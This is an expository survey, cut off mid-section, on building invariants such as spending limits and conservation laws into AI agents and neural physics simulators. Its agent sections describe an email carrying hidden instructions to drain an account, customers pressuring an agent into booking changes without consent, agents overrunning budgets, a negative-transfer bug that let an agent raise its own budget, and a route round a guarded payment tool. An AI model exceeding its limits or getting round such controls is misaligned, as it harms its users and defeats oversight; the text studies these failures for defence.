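# Architectural Invariants and the Safety of Long Agent Rollouts

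## Agent rollouts, invariants and where an invariant can be built in

An architectural invariant is a property that a system's design guarantees, however long the system runs. Computer scientists have for decades proved that programs work by using loop invariants, which are statements that remain true after every pass through a loop. More recently, researchers have built laws such as the conservation of energy into neural networks that simulate physical systems, so that no prediction can break those laws. AI agents now carry out tasks of hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. This has raised the question of whether safety properties could be built into agents in the same way, so that they hold at every step.

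### The agent loop and the simulator loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Program code first assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces tokens, which are small units of text. These form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the code executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool call, which may happen after hundreds of tool calls.

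Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so a wrong guess at step 3 is still in the input at step 40, along with whatever the agent did based on it. A model accepts only a limited number of tokens at once. When the prompt nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version, and the agent continues from that.

A learned simulator has the same structure. In *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, Köhler (2026) studies networks that learn from conventional simulation software to predict physical behavior, such as how a fluid will move, with less computation. In the standard setup, the network trains on pairs of consecutive states and learns a function f that maps the earlier state to the later one. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so uₙ₊₁ = f(uₙ). Every input after the first is then the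 network's own output, although the network was trained only on inputs from the conventional software.

Both are rollouts, meaning runs in which each step takes the system's own earlier outputs as input. Researchers measure a rollout's length, called its horizon, in steps or, for agents, in the time a skilled human would need for the task. An agent also takes in new material from outside during the run. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, write each step as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ), which is Köhler's equation with aₜ and ξₜ added. The state sₜ holds everything that affects future behavior, such as the conversation so far and the condition of the tools; aₜ is the action the model selects; and ξₜ is whatever users and outside systems contribute.

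### What makes a statement an invariant

An invariant is a statement about the state that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. *Lecture 04*, from an MIT course on mathematics for computer science (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024), illustrates this with a sliding puzzle. Eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a three-by-three board, and the tiles are in order except that 8 comes before 7. Reading row by row, exactly one pair of tiles is in the wrong order. A sideways move doesn't change the reading order, and a vertical move carries one tile past two others, which changes the number of wrongly ordered pairs by two or not at all. The number therefore stays odd after every move. The solved board has zero such pairs, so no sequence of moves can reach it. This proof covers every strategy a player might try without examining each one.

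The reasoning is by induction. The statement holds at step 0, and if it holds at step n, it also holds at step n + 1, because every permitted step preserves it. It therefore holds at every step. Whoever checks the proof has to examine only a single step, however long the rollout is.

"Permitted" has to cover everything that can change the state, including people. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an agent system in which a human supervisor can overrule the automatic checks. Sterling's proof for that version depends on the assumption that each of the supervisor's decisions also preserves the invariants.

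### An office agent with 500 dollars

Suppose an office agent orders supplies and books rooms, and its owner wants it to spend no more than 500 dollars. It can spend money only through a payment tool, which is ordinary code outside the model. The code stores a balance B, which starts at 500. When the model proposes a payment p, the code checks whether p is greater than zero and no greater than B. If so, it pays p and lowers B by p. Otherwise, it pays nothing and returns an error message.

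Let S be the total paid so far. The invariant is that S + B = 500 and B is at least 0. At the start S is 0 and B is 500, so both parts hold. A payment that passes the check raises S by p and lowers B by p, so their sum doesn't change, and B stays at or above 0 because p was no greater than B. Refused payments and the agent's other actions change neither S nor B. By induction, both parts hold after every step, so S can never exceed 500.

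For example, after payments of 180 and 240 dollars from a budget of 500, the balance is 80. If the model then proposes a payment of 95, the tool rejects it. If the model next proposes 80, the tool pays, and every later proposal fails. The total never exceeds 500 dollars, however many steps the agent takes. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so the limit holds even if the model is confused, is replaced, or reads an email with hidden instructions to empty the account.

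The proof needs the sum S + B because knowing only that total spending is at most 500 before a payment does not ensure that it stays within 500 afterward, even if the payment passes the check. If the agent had spent 450 dollars while the stored balance wrongly stood at 200, a payment of 100 would pass the check and break the limit. The guarantee therefore depends on the stored balance matching the money actually spent, and real systems have gotten this wrong.

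One such slip occurred in Concordat, a software library that restricts which tools an agent can use at each stage of a conversation and lets one agent transfer part of its budget to another. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) reports that an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount. The next version fixed this flaw, which mattered because a single faulty permitted step is enough to invalidate the induction.

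Timing is a more common hazard. In Sterling's example, two agents share 100,000 dollars; one may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. Each payment is within the limit when its agent checks the balance, but together they exceed it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets and tested several remedies. A four-line counter kept a single agent within its cap in all 30 runs. Parallel agents sharing one budget without proper locking exceeded it in all 30 runs, but with a correctly locked counter they exceeded it in none. Checking the balance and deducting from it must form one indivisible step. Sterling's solution is to have one component with access to the whole state approve or reject every proposal.

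Some costs, such as the price of a call to a language model, are also unknown until the agent has incurred them. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a software platform for running agents that reserves the maximum amount before the call and settles the actual amount afterwards.

Even a perfect limit doesn't ensure that the payments are wise. The agent can spend all 500 dollars on toner for a printer the office no longer owns, or pay a forged invoice, without violating the invariant. It can also buy nothing, because the limit is a safety property, which requires only that something bad never happens. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that trade and make payments, treats spending limits and the match between a payment and its intended purpose as separate problems. The limit itself can also be badly chosen, and Sterling notes that the system will enforce a poorly specified invariant as faithfully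 as a good one.

### Conserved quantities, safe sets and one-way quantities

The payment tool contains three things that people call invariants. One is the sum S + B, a conserved quantity, which means that it is computed from the state but stays the same when the state changes. Abel and colleagues compare this sort of invariant to total energy in physics, where a system cannot reach a state whose energy differs from that of its starting state.

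The condition that B is at least 0 instead defines a safe set, the states that count as safe, within which the balance may take any value. The set is forward invariant if no permitted step leads out of it. Ramnauth and colleagues derive a test for single actions from this property. An action is admissible if the next state lies in the safe set whatever users and outside systems contribute. The test is easy for payments, because the admissible sums are exactly those up to B. It is far harder for a conversation with a distressed person, because nobody has a full description of how the conversation will unfold or of which states are safe.

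Finally, total spending S can only rise. Likewise, the software in Sterling's system can add entries to the decision log but never remove them. One-way rules like these are weaker than conservation but are sometimes all a designer needs. For instance, Khan's budget software prevents a program from copying an allowance but lets it discard one, because a lost allowance can only reduce spending.

### Hard and soft constraints

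Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024), in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*, distinguish hard from soft constraints in networks that model physical systems. The structure of the system makes a hard constraint impossible to violate. A soft constraint is a penalty during training that pushes the network towards predictions that obey the constraint. The penalty no longer acts once training ends, and the network has the same structure as one trained without it. The difference between hard and soft constraints may take many steps to appear. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026), a network trained with an energy penalty drifted less at first than one with energy conservation built into its structure, but over 2,000 steps only the network with built-in conservation stayed bounded.

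An instruction in an agent's prompt is a soft constraint. Sikaroudi tested one on a simulated airline desk, where the agent must obtain an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. The simulated customers were told to push back the first time with a line such as "just do it and stop asking". With the rule in the prompt, an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5 made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs. In the other arm, Concordat withheld the tools that alter bookings until the customer's latest message contained the word, and the agent made no such changes. Neither agent broke the rule with cooperative customers, so a test with only those customers would have shown no difference between the soft constraint and the hard one.

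Sikaroudi cautions that the zero was certain in advance, because the software and the measurement used the same test for a "yes". A customer who wrote "yes, but not that one" would have unlocked the tools. The hard constraint applied to a word in a message, which is only a stand-in for consent. The same problem arises whenever a learned judge supplies the test. In an example from Ramnauth and colleagues, a monitor scores replies to a frustrated user for empathy and requires at least 0.50. A reply that scores 0.47 passes with a tolerance of 0.05 but fails with a tolerance of 0.01. Code can enforce either threshold without exception, but the score is still an estimate of empathy.

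A monitor also has to act in time. Ramnauth and colleagues distinguish detecting a violation from preventing one. In their account, a classifier that flags a bad action after the fact provides a diagnosis, but a guarantee requires a rule that removes the action before it takes effect.

### Four places to install an invariant

Designers can install an invariant in the network's layers, in the choice of output tokens, in an enforcement layer or in the environment.

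A constraint built into a network's layers is part of the function the network computes. Rudolph and colleagues give the softmax layer as an everyday example. It turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Language models end in a softmax layer, so their output probabilities add up to 1 at the millionth step just as they do at the first. A 500-dollar limit is harder to build into the layers. A language model's behavior emerges from statistical patterns in its training text, and Ramnauth and colleagues point out that it is difficult to express human rules directly inside that process.

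The next place to build in an invariant is the choice of output tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and separate code can exclude tokens that would break a given pattern before one is chosen. Libraries such as Outlines do this to guarantee that an output has the correct format. In principle, the same method could exclude digits that would form an amount above the balance. The method constrains the form of the output, so a correctly formatted payment order can still name the wrong supplier.

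An enforcement layer is ordinary code outside the model that checks each proposed action and can block it. The payment tool and Concordat are both examples, although Concordat mostly works by withholding tools so that there is less to block.

The environment is everything the agent acts on and the permissions that control access to it. A prepaid card with 500 dollars on it would cap spending at that amount even if the payment code had a bug. File permissions and a closed network connection work the same way, but only for the routes they cover. Bolin explains that in Codex, the restrictions on files and network access apply to the built-in tool for running commands, while tools from other suppliers need their own safeguards. Similarly, an office agent with a guarded payment tool could bypass that tool's spending limit by using a credit card number saved in its browser.

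Here "architectural" covers all four places, because in each the guarantee comes from how the system is built and holds whatever the model has learned. Only a constraint in the network's layers matches the physics case literally. A simulator that conserves energy does so in the numbers it predicts, whereas a payment check doesn't change the model but limits what its outputs can do. The question is whether these broader guarantees can keep an agent safe over a long rollout as conservation laws keep a simulation stable, and how much of what people mean by safety they can cover.

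## How conservation laws are built into neural networks and what they do for long simulations

Physical simulators offer the most direct test of built-in invariants, because a conventional solver supplies the correct answer and a rollout can run for thousands of steps. Built-in conservation laws have often kept simulations stable, but they have less reliably made them accurate. Some simulations obeyed the law exactly while the rest of the prediction was badly wrong.

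### Physics-informed training is a soft constraint

Physics-informed neural networks, the best-known way of combining neural networks with physics, do not guarantee that a conservation law holds. Training tries to reduce a loss that includes a term for how far the predictions depart from a known equation, so the law is only a soft constraint. Wang, Wei and Ling (2026) point out in *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* that a small violation at the points sampled in training is not the same as an exact conservation law over repeated steps. A network that changes the total charge slightly at each step can perform very well on single-step tests and still accumulate a large error over a rollout.

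In *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) compared three neural networks on a simulated system of chemical reactions, which rearrange nitrogen and oxygen atoms but never create or destroy them. The first network had no constraint, and the second had a penalty for violations. The third could only produce changes that keep the number of atoms of each element the same. To build it, Yu and colleagues wrote the atom counts of each compound into a matrix M and computed a second matrix B for which MB = 0. The network outputs a list of numbers r, and the concentrations change at the rate Br. Since M(Br) = 0 for every r, no output can change the total number of atoms of either element.

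The penalty reduced the average violation from 0.0068 to 0.00011, and the built-in constraint reduced it to 0.000001. But the penalty also raised the average squared prediction error to about 12,000 times that of the unconstrained network, while the network with the built-in constraint had the lowest error of the three. Yu and colleagues used only one penalty weight in this comparison, and a smaller weight might have increased the error less. Still, training with any penalty has to balance fitting the data against reducing the violation, whereas training with a built-in constraint only has to fit the data.

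In another of their experiments, built-in conservation helped only in longer runs. The system was an oscillator that loses energy to a heat bath, so the total energy of the oscillator and bath stays constant. At twice the length of the training run, a network with a physics-informed penalty had a slightly smaller energy error than one with built-in conservation (0.00085 against 0.00092). At ten times that length, the penalty network's error had grown to 0.0049, while the conserving network's was 0.0013.

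### An output layer that closes a budget

The simplest structural constraint is an output layer that makes its outputs sum to a required total. Suppose 10 units of water enter a full reservoir every hour and leave through three channels, so the outflows must sum to 10. A network predicts 4.2, 3.1 and 3.0, which sum to 10.3.

The layer can close the budget by residual, keeping the first two predictions and computing the third flow as whatever remains, 10 − 4.2 − 3.1 = 2.7. It can also use projection, which moves the prediction to the nearest set of numbers that satisfies the rule. Here the predicted flows exceed the budget by 0.3, so the layer subtracts 0.1 from each.

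| | Flow 1 | Flow 2 | Flow 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Corrected by residual | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Corrected by projection | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 10 |
| True flows in this example | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 10 |

Both corrections make the sum exact for any prediction, but the individual flows can still be wrong. In the table, both leave the third flow far too high, and projection moves the first flow further from its true value. Either correction would leave predicted flows of 10, 0 and 0 unchanged because they already sum to 10.

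The advantage of projection is that it never increases the total squared error if the true flows obey the rule. In the example, the error falls from 1.65 to 1.62, and the difference of 0.03 equals the squared size of the correction, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The residual method can increase the error because it puts the whole correction into one flow. If the true flows were 4.0, 3.0 and 3.0, it would change the third prediction, which was already correct.

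Climate researchers have used such layers in networks that simulate convection, and the layers balanced the budgets to within rounding error without making the predictions worse. The same method works on large grids. Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, simulated waves in a closed body of water on a 100 by 100 grid. The network predicts how much the water surface will rise or fall in each cell, and the output layer subtracts the average change from each cell's prediction, so the total volume of water stays the same.

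### Projection onto the permitted states

Many physical laws must hold in every small region, not only in total. In an incompressible fluid such as water, as much fluid must enter each grid cell as leaves it. The fluid must also have the right velocity where it touches a wall. Zhou, Xian and Yang (2026), in *Learning Autoregressive Neural Operators on Solver-Defined Physical Constraint Manifolds*, write all such conditions as one equation, Cu = b, which every permitted state must satisfy. Here u is the list of velocities, the matrix C computes the constrained quantities, and b holds their required values.

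Their simulator takes each step as follows:

1. The network proposes a change to the current state.
2. A fixed layer replaces the proposal with the nearest change v for which Cv = 0.
3. The simulator adds v to the state.
4. A second fixed layer moves the result to the nearest permitted state.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the payment tool. If the current state satisfies Cu = b, then C(u + v) = Cu + Cv = b + 0, so the next state satisfies it too. The proof holds for any network, even a badly trained or random one.

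The fourth step would change nothing with exact arithmetic, but on a computer the second step often relies on an approximate calculation that leaves a small violation, and these violations can add up. The fourth step resets the violation at every time step to whatever precision the calculation achieves. Zhou and colleagues tested this on fluid in a box with a moving lid. After 50 time steps, the full method violated incompressibility by about 0.000001 on their measure, compared with about 0.06 without the fourth step.

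In the same test, the second step discarded about 88 percent of the squared size of the network's proposed changes. Most of what the network proposed was therefore impermissible, and the useful prediction was in the small part that remained. Projection can also be slow. With it, the simulation of the box ran about 42 times slower than with the same kind of network without constraints, though still 6.4 times faster than with the conventional solver. For a fluid without walls, where the projection has a simple formula, the slowdown was only 37 percent.

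In that second test, the unconstrained network produced infinite or undefined values before step 50. A network with a penalty for violating incompressibility gave finite values, with a relative error of 0.056 and a violation of about 0.01. The network with built-in projection had an error of 0.043 and a violation of about 0.000003. At this length, projection reduced the violation far more than the penalty did, but it was only somewhat more accurate.

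Zhou and colleagues also included a network that predicts the whole next state and projects it once at the end. On a finer grid than it had trained on, its predictions still satisfied incompressibility to about one part in 100,000, but their average error after 50 steps was more than 5,000 times the size of the flow. Incompressibility doesn't limit how large the velocities can grow, as long as inflow and outflow balance in every cell.

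### A learned energy and a symplectic update

Energy is harder to conserve than a total, because it depends on the state in a more complicated way and the modeler may not know its formula. Hamiltonian neural networks address this with a result from classical mechanics. A mechanical system has positions q and momenta p, where momentum is mass times velocity. If H(q, p) is its total energy, it moves according to Hamilton's equations:

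dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Energy is conserved because of the minus sign. By the chain rule, dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt). Substituting the two equations gives (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. This holds for any smooth function H, including one a neural network has learned.

A Hamiltonian network takes a system's state and outputs a single number, the learned energy, instead of predicting the next state directly. Software then computes the derivatives of that energy and uses Hamilton's equations to advance the system. If the simulation ran in continuous time, a badly trained network would conserve its learned energy as strictly as a well-trained one.

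But a computer has to move in steps of finite length h, which can break the guarantee. For a weight on a spring with H = (p² + q²)/2, the most obvious update computes both changes from the old values, so the new position is q + hp and the new momentum is p − hq. Each step then multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1 percent per step and is about 21,000 times too large after 1,000 steps.

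A symplectic update avoids this growth by preserving the geometric structure of Hamilton's equations. The simplest one computes the new momentum first, p′ = p − hq, and then uses it to update the position, q′ = q + hp′. This keeps the quantity p² + q² − hpq exactly constant. Half of that quantity differs from the energy only by the small term hpq/2. If the weight starts at rest at q = 1 and h = 0.1, the energy oscillates within about 5 percent of its starting value, however long the simulation runs.

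The same thing happens only approximately in more complicated systems. A symplectic update nearly conserves a modified energy close to H. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* uses a learned energy as H and leapfrog, a common symplectic method, as the update. The gap between the modified energy and the learned one is proportional to the square of the step length, so halving the step length cuts the gap to a quarter.

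A second source of error is the difference between the learned energy and the true energy, which shorter time steps don't reduce. The network learned its energy function from examples, and wherever that function is wrong, the simulation conserves the wrong quantity. The theorem about the modified energy also assumes that the rollout stays within a bounded region, so it can't prove that a rollout will do so. Whether the true energy stays bounded has to be tested by experiment.

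### Three-body gravity over 2,000 steps

*Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* tested five networks of nearly equal size on a system of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Each network learned to predict one step ahead and then produced rollouts of 2,000 steps, 100 times the length of the training trajectories. There were 192 rollouts per network, from 64 starting states in each of three training runs.

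The first network predicted the next state without constraints. The second and third had the same design plus a penalty for any change in the true energy, with a weight of 1 in one and 100 in the other. The fourth was a neural ODE, in which a network learns how fast the state is changing and a standard numerical method uses that rate to advance the state. The fifth used a learned energy function and a symplectic update. The table gives the energy drift, the absolute change in the true energy since the start divided by the size of the starting energy. Entries are for the median rollout, and ranges show differences between training runs.

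| Network | Drift at 100 steps | Drift at 500 steps | Drift at 2,000 steps | Rollouts with infinite or undefined values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 of 192 |
| Energy penalty, weight 1 | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 of 192 |
| Energy penalty, weight 100 | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
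| Learned energy, symplectic update | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

Only the symplectic network was "bounded", meaning that its drift stayed below 10,000 in every rollout. Its energy was still wrong by 710 percent of the starting value (a drift of 7.1), and its predicted paths were far from the true ones. The conventional solver that generated the data had a drift of only about 0.01, so step length probably explains little of this error. Most of it must come from the difference between the learned energy and the true one.

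At 100 steps, the network with the heavy penalty was about 36 times better than the symplectic network, and the neural ODE was five times better. A developer who tested only short rollouts would have chosen one of those two. The penalty also used the exact formula for the true energy, which designers often don't have.

The gravity test changed several features at once, so it doesn't show whether the learned energy or the symplectic update was responsible. A second experiment separated them by fitting simpler models to connected oscillators and running each with three update methods, only some of which were symplectic. Under all three methods, the largest energy error was far smaller for models with an energy function (0.0005 to 0.0008) than for models without one (0.31 to 0.33).

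The reason was a small false force that the researchers had added to the training data, which pushes the system around in circles. Such a force can add energy on every lap, and no energy function can produce it, so only the models without an energy function learned it. When the researchers removed the force from the data, both kinds of model had small errors, 0.0007 and 0.002. In this experiment, the built-in law helped by preventing models from learning one particular kind of mistake.

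### When the built-in law does not fit

Conservation did not help the gravity network when the force law changed. The researchers trained it on attraction and then reversed the sign of the gravitational constant G, so that the bodies should repel one another. The network received the new value of G as an input, but its rollouts were still closer to attraction than to repulsion in every test. They remained bounded, so a stability check would not have caught the error. Training on more trajectories increased the error on repulsion from 0.76 with 32 trajectories to 2.67 with 512, because all of the additional examples showed attraction.

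The researchers solved this problem with a different structure. They made the network learn a force pattern that the software multiplies by G, so reversing the sign of G reverses every force. This network followed the repulsive law at all three strengths they tried, with errors between 0.03 and 0.18. However, a network with the multiplier but no conserved energy still diverged over 2,000 steps.

The multiplier also worked only when nothing could bypass it. When the researchers added an unconstrained path beside it, training routed about 42 percent of the force through that path, and the predictions for repulsion got worse. Penalizing the extra path cut that path's share to 0.01 percent and restored most of the accuracy.

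A built-in law can also be wrong for the system. A network that conserves energy can't reproduce the energy a real system loses to friction. The usual remedy is to add a separate friction term, constrained so that it can only remove energy. Such a network lost energy at 42 percent of the true rate under weak drag and 69 percent under strong drag.

In the most troubling case, the researchers generated data in which the force depended on G², so reversing the sign of G should change nothing. They trained a network whose structure made the force proportional to G. On data like its training data, the network's error was 0.014, close to the 0.010 of the correct design. But for negative G, it wrongly predicted that the force would reverse, and no test with positive values of G would have revealed the mistake.

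### Exact charge in a simulated gas

Wang and colleagues, who also worked on the gravity study, tested conservation of electric charge. Their system is a simplified plasma, a gas of electrons and ions, in a row of 16 cells between two walls that no particle crosses. The electrons and ions create an electric field that moves them, so an error in one step changes the forces in the next.

The conserving simulator uses a conventional formula to compute the flow across each boundary between neighboring cells, and a network may add a small correction. The simulator subtracts each flow from one cell and adds it to the next, so the total can't change, whatever the network outputs. For example, if 0.02 units of electrons leave cell 3 for cell 4, cell 3 loses 0.02 and cell 4 gains 0.02. The competing network instead predicts the next state of all cells directly, and Wang and colleagues also gave it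 three partial remedies.

| Simulator, over 128 steps | Error in the state | Error in total charge |
|---|---|---|
| Conserving flows with learned correction | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Conserving flows without a network | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Direct prediction | 42 | 4.5 |
| Direct, with the electric field recomputed | 25 | 0.26 |
| Direct, with total charge corrected | 67 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Direct, trained on four-step rollouts | 27 | 2.8 |

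Correcting the total charge after each step made the total almost exact but increased the error in the state. The correction raised the density of either the electrons or the ions by the same amount in every cell. This restored the total but put charge in the wrong places, which distorted the electric field and therefore the next step. The correction was also cruder than the projection in the reservoir example, because it didn't move to the nearest permitted state. Even a perfect projection reduces the error only within a single step and doesn't control how later steps change the remaining error.

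This test greatly exaggerates the advantage of the conserving simulator, because the conventional formula inside the simulator also generated the data. The formula was largely reproducing its own results, which is why the version without a network was the most accurate. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues added a hidden flow to the data that the formula does not include. The conserving simulator still did much better than direct prediction, with an error of 0.040 against 1.56. But the network contributed almost nothing to this advantage, since the conserving formula alone had an error of 0.041.

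The conserving simulator had the smaller rollout error in 60 of 64 configurations, but the smaller single-step error in only 19. In one of the four exceptions, its rollout error was 0.040, compared with 0.014 for a direct network with an extra layer. The other three came from a stress test with densities close to zero, where its error was 2.5 and the direct network's was between 0.28 and 0.45. The conserving simulator still kept the total charge exact to within rounding error in all four cases, so the better simulator for such cases depends on whether the user needs a correct total or a correct state.

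A calculation can fail even when it conserves a quantity exactly. On a grid of 64 cells, the conventional formula became unstable and at one point produced a density of about −20, where densities should be positive and near 1. A safeguard in the software removed the negative values, and the total charge stayed exact throughout, so monitoring only the total would not have revealed the failure.

### Symmetry helped more than conservation

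Designers can also build symmetries into a simulator. For example, rotating a pool of water by 90 degrees should rotate its waves but not otherwise change how they develop. An ordinary network learns this from examples, and only imperfectly. An equivariant network has layers that guarantee that rotating the input rotates the output. Symmetries and conservation laws are closely related in physics, so it was unclear whether adding one to a network that already had the other would help.

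Huang and Greenberg tested conservation and symmetry, separately and together, in networks with the same number of adjustable parameters. In the wave simulation, symmetry reduced the error more than conservation did. After one simulated hour, the error was 0.14 without constraints, 0.10 with conservation of water volume, 0.035 with rotational symmetry, and 0.032 with volume conservation and both rotational and reflection symmetry.

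After 25 simulated hours, or 300 steps, only the network with all of these constraints still gave useful predictions, with an error of 0.14. Some rollouts of the network that only conserved volume had diverged to infinity. Volume conservation can't prevent this, because a crest that is 1,000 meters too high and a trough that is 1,000 meters too low cancel out in the total. The network with only volume conservation and rotation avoided infinite values, but its error reached 1,743. Even its total volume was no longer right, probably because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers.

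The pattern was similar for a turbulent fluid. After 60 simulated seconds, the error was 3.3 without constraints, 1.7 with conservation of mass and momentum, 1.4 with symmetry, and 1.2 with both. Training the fully constrained network on its own predictions reduced the error to 1.06, so built-in structure and better training can complement each other.

Huang and Greenberg also applied the method to measurements of real ocean currents. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, the constrained network had an error of 0.88, compared with 1.52 for the unconstrained one. By 120 hours, the correlation between the constrained network's forecast and the measured currents was only 0.11. Huang and Greenberg note that it remains unclear how the constraints limit the accumulation of errors.

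### A bound instead of a conserved quantity

Some systems, such as weather and turbulence, don't conserve energy and don't allow long forecasts of their exact state. They are chaotic, meaning tiny differences between two starting states grow until the two paths are unrelated. Over a long run, a simulator can at best produce typical states with the right frequency, and it can't do that if its values grow without bound.

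Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, designed a network that provably stays bounded. It learns a function V that is zero at a central state and increases with distance from it. The function resembles an energy but need not correspond to the physical one. The states with V no greater than a constant c form an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. An output layer then enforces the condition

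V(next state) ≤ α × max(V(current state), c)

where α is slightly less than 1. Suppose that α is 0.99, c is 10 and the current value of V is 50. The next value can be at most 49.5, the one after that about 49, and so on until the rollout enters the ellipsoid. Once V is 10 or less, the next value can be at most 9.9, so the rollout never leaves. In the terms used for agents, the ellipsoid is a forward invariant set.

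If the network's prediction satisfies the condition, the layer passes it on nearly unchanged. Otherwise, the layer uses an explicit formula to project the prediction onto the surface where V equals the limit. Training requires a smooth transition between the two cases, and the smoothing lets V exceed the limit by up to 0.9 percent. Goertzen and colleagues set α to 0.99 to leave room for this, since 0.99 × 1.009 is still below 1. Their proof therefore covers the network as it actually runs. Unlike the theorem for symplectic updates, it doesn't assume that the rollout stays bounded.

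The design was tested on three chaotic systems. On a small model of atmospheric convection, the constrained network ran for 40,000 steps and reproduced the shape of the system's long-run behavior. On an unstable one-dimensional system, an unconstrained network blew up within 2,000 steps, while the constrained network remained stable. The constraint also reduced a standard measure of the mismatch between the predicted and true distributions of values from 0.63 to 0.02 on that system, and from 0.14 to 0.06 on a turbulent fluid simulated for 10,000 steps.

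The guarantee covers only the bound, and the good statistics are an experimental result. A simulator that jumped to the central state and stayed there would satisfy the condition. The bound can also be too loose to be useful, because a large enough ellipsoid contains every state that a failing simulator might reach. Goertzen and colleagues therefore add a soft penalty on large ellipsoids to the training loss. The trained network can't break the bound, but how tight the bound is depends on this penalty.

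## How errors grow with the length of a rollout

A simulator's errors can grow even when its values stay within a bound, and an agent can likewise go further wrong without crashing. How fast errors grow depends on how often steps go wrong and how later steps affect those mistakes. For a run of 1,000 steps, predictions from researchers' models range from near-certain failure to no effect of length.

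### A constant chance of error at every step

The simplest model assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing T steps is then p^T. With p = 0.99, it is 37 percent after 100 steps. To find the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, set p^T equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

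T = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in a 2023 slide deck, which includes a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, using its own earlier output as input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes similar assumptions but draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

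The main reply to LeCun is that agents can notice and correct their errors. A coding agent that mistypes a file name gets an error message and tries again. If an agent errs at 1 percent of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1 percent of steps leave lasting damage, and the 50 percent horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, both because agents can correct themselves and because they found that accuracy doesn't stay constant during a task. But some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

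### Errors that later steps shrink or amplify

In a physical simulation, errors have a size, and the system itself can change that size. Let dₜ be the distance between the simulated state and the true state after t steps. During the next step, the true dynamics multiply this distance by at most some factor L, and the network adds a new error of at most e. Therefore

dₜ₊₁ ≤ L·dₜ + e

If the rollout starts from the correct state, the distance is at most e after one step, Le + e after two and L²e + Le + e after three. After T steps, the bound is e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1), or eT if L = 1. The table shows this bound for e = 0.01.

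| Factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 12 | 1,378 |

All three systems look similar after 10 steps. With L = 0.9, old errors shrink as new ones are added, so the distance never exceeds 0.1. With L = 1.1, each error grows by up to 10 percent per step, and the earliest errors soon dominate the total. The figure of 1,378 is a worst case. In many real systems two states can't be that far apart, and errors in different directions may partly cancel.

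The bound also requires that e hold at every state the rollout reaches, including unfamiliar states caused by the network's own errors. Single-step tests usually start from correct states, so a good score on them doesn't show that e holds throughout a rollout.

It is hard to say what L would be for agents, because there is no obvious distance between two versions of a codebase. But their errors can still shrink or grow. A failing software test pushes a coding agent back towards a working program, much as a small L would. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the ways agents fail on long tasks, gives an example of an error growing. An agent builds a database table early on and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis reuses that table, so one small omission inflates all the results.

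### What imitation learning predicts

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which is a form of imitation. Imitation learning theory is about how well a learner performs when it copies an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Suppose the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε in situations that the demonstrations cover. Its first mistake can take it into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it hasn't learned what to do.

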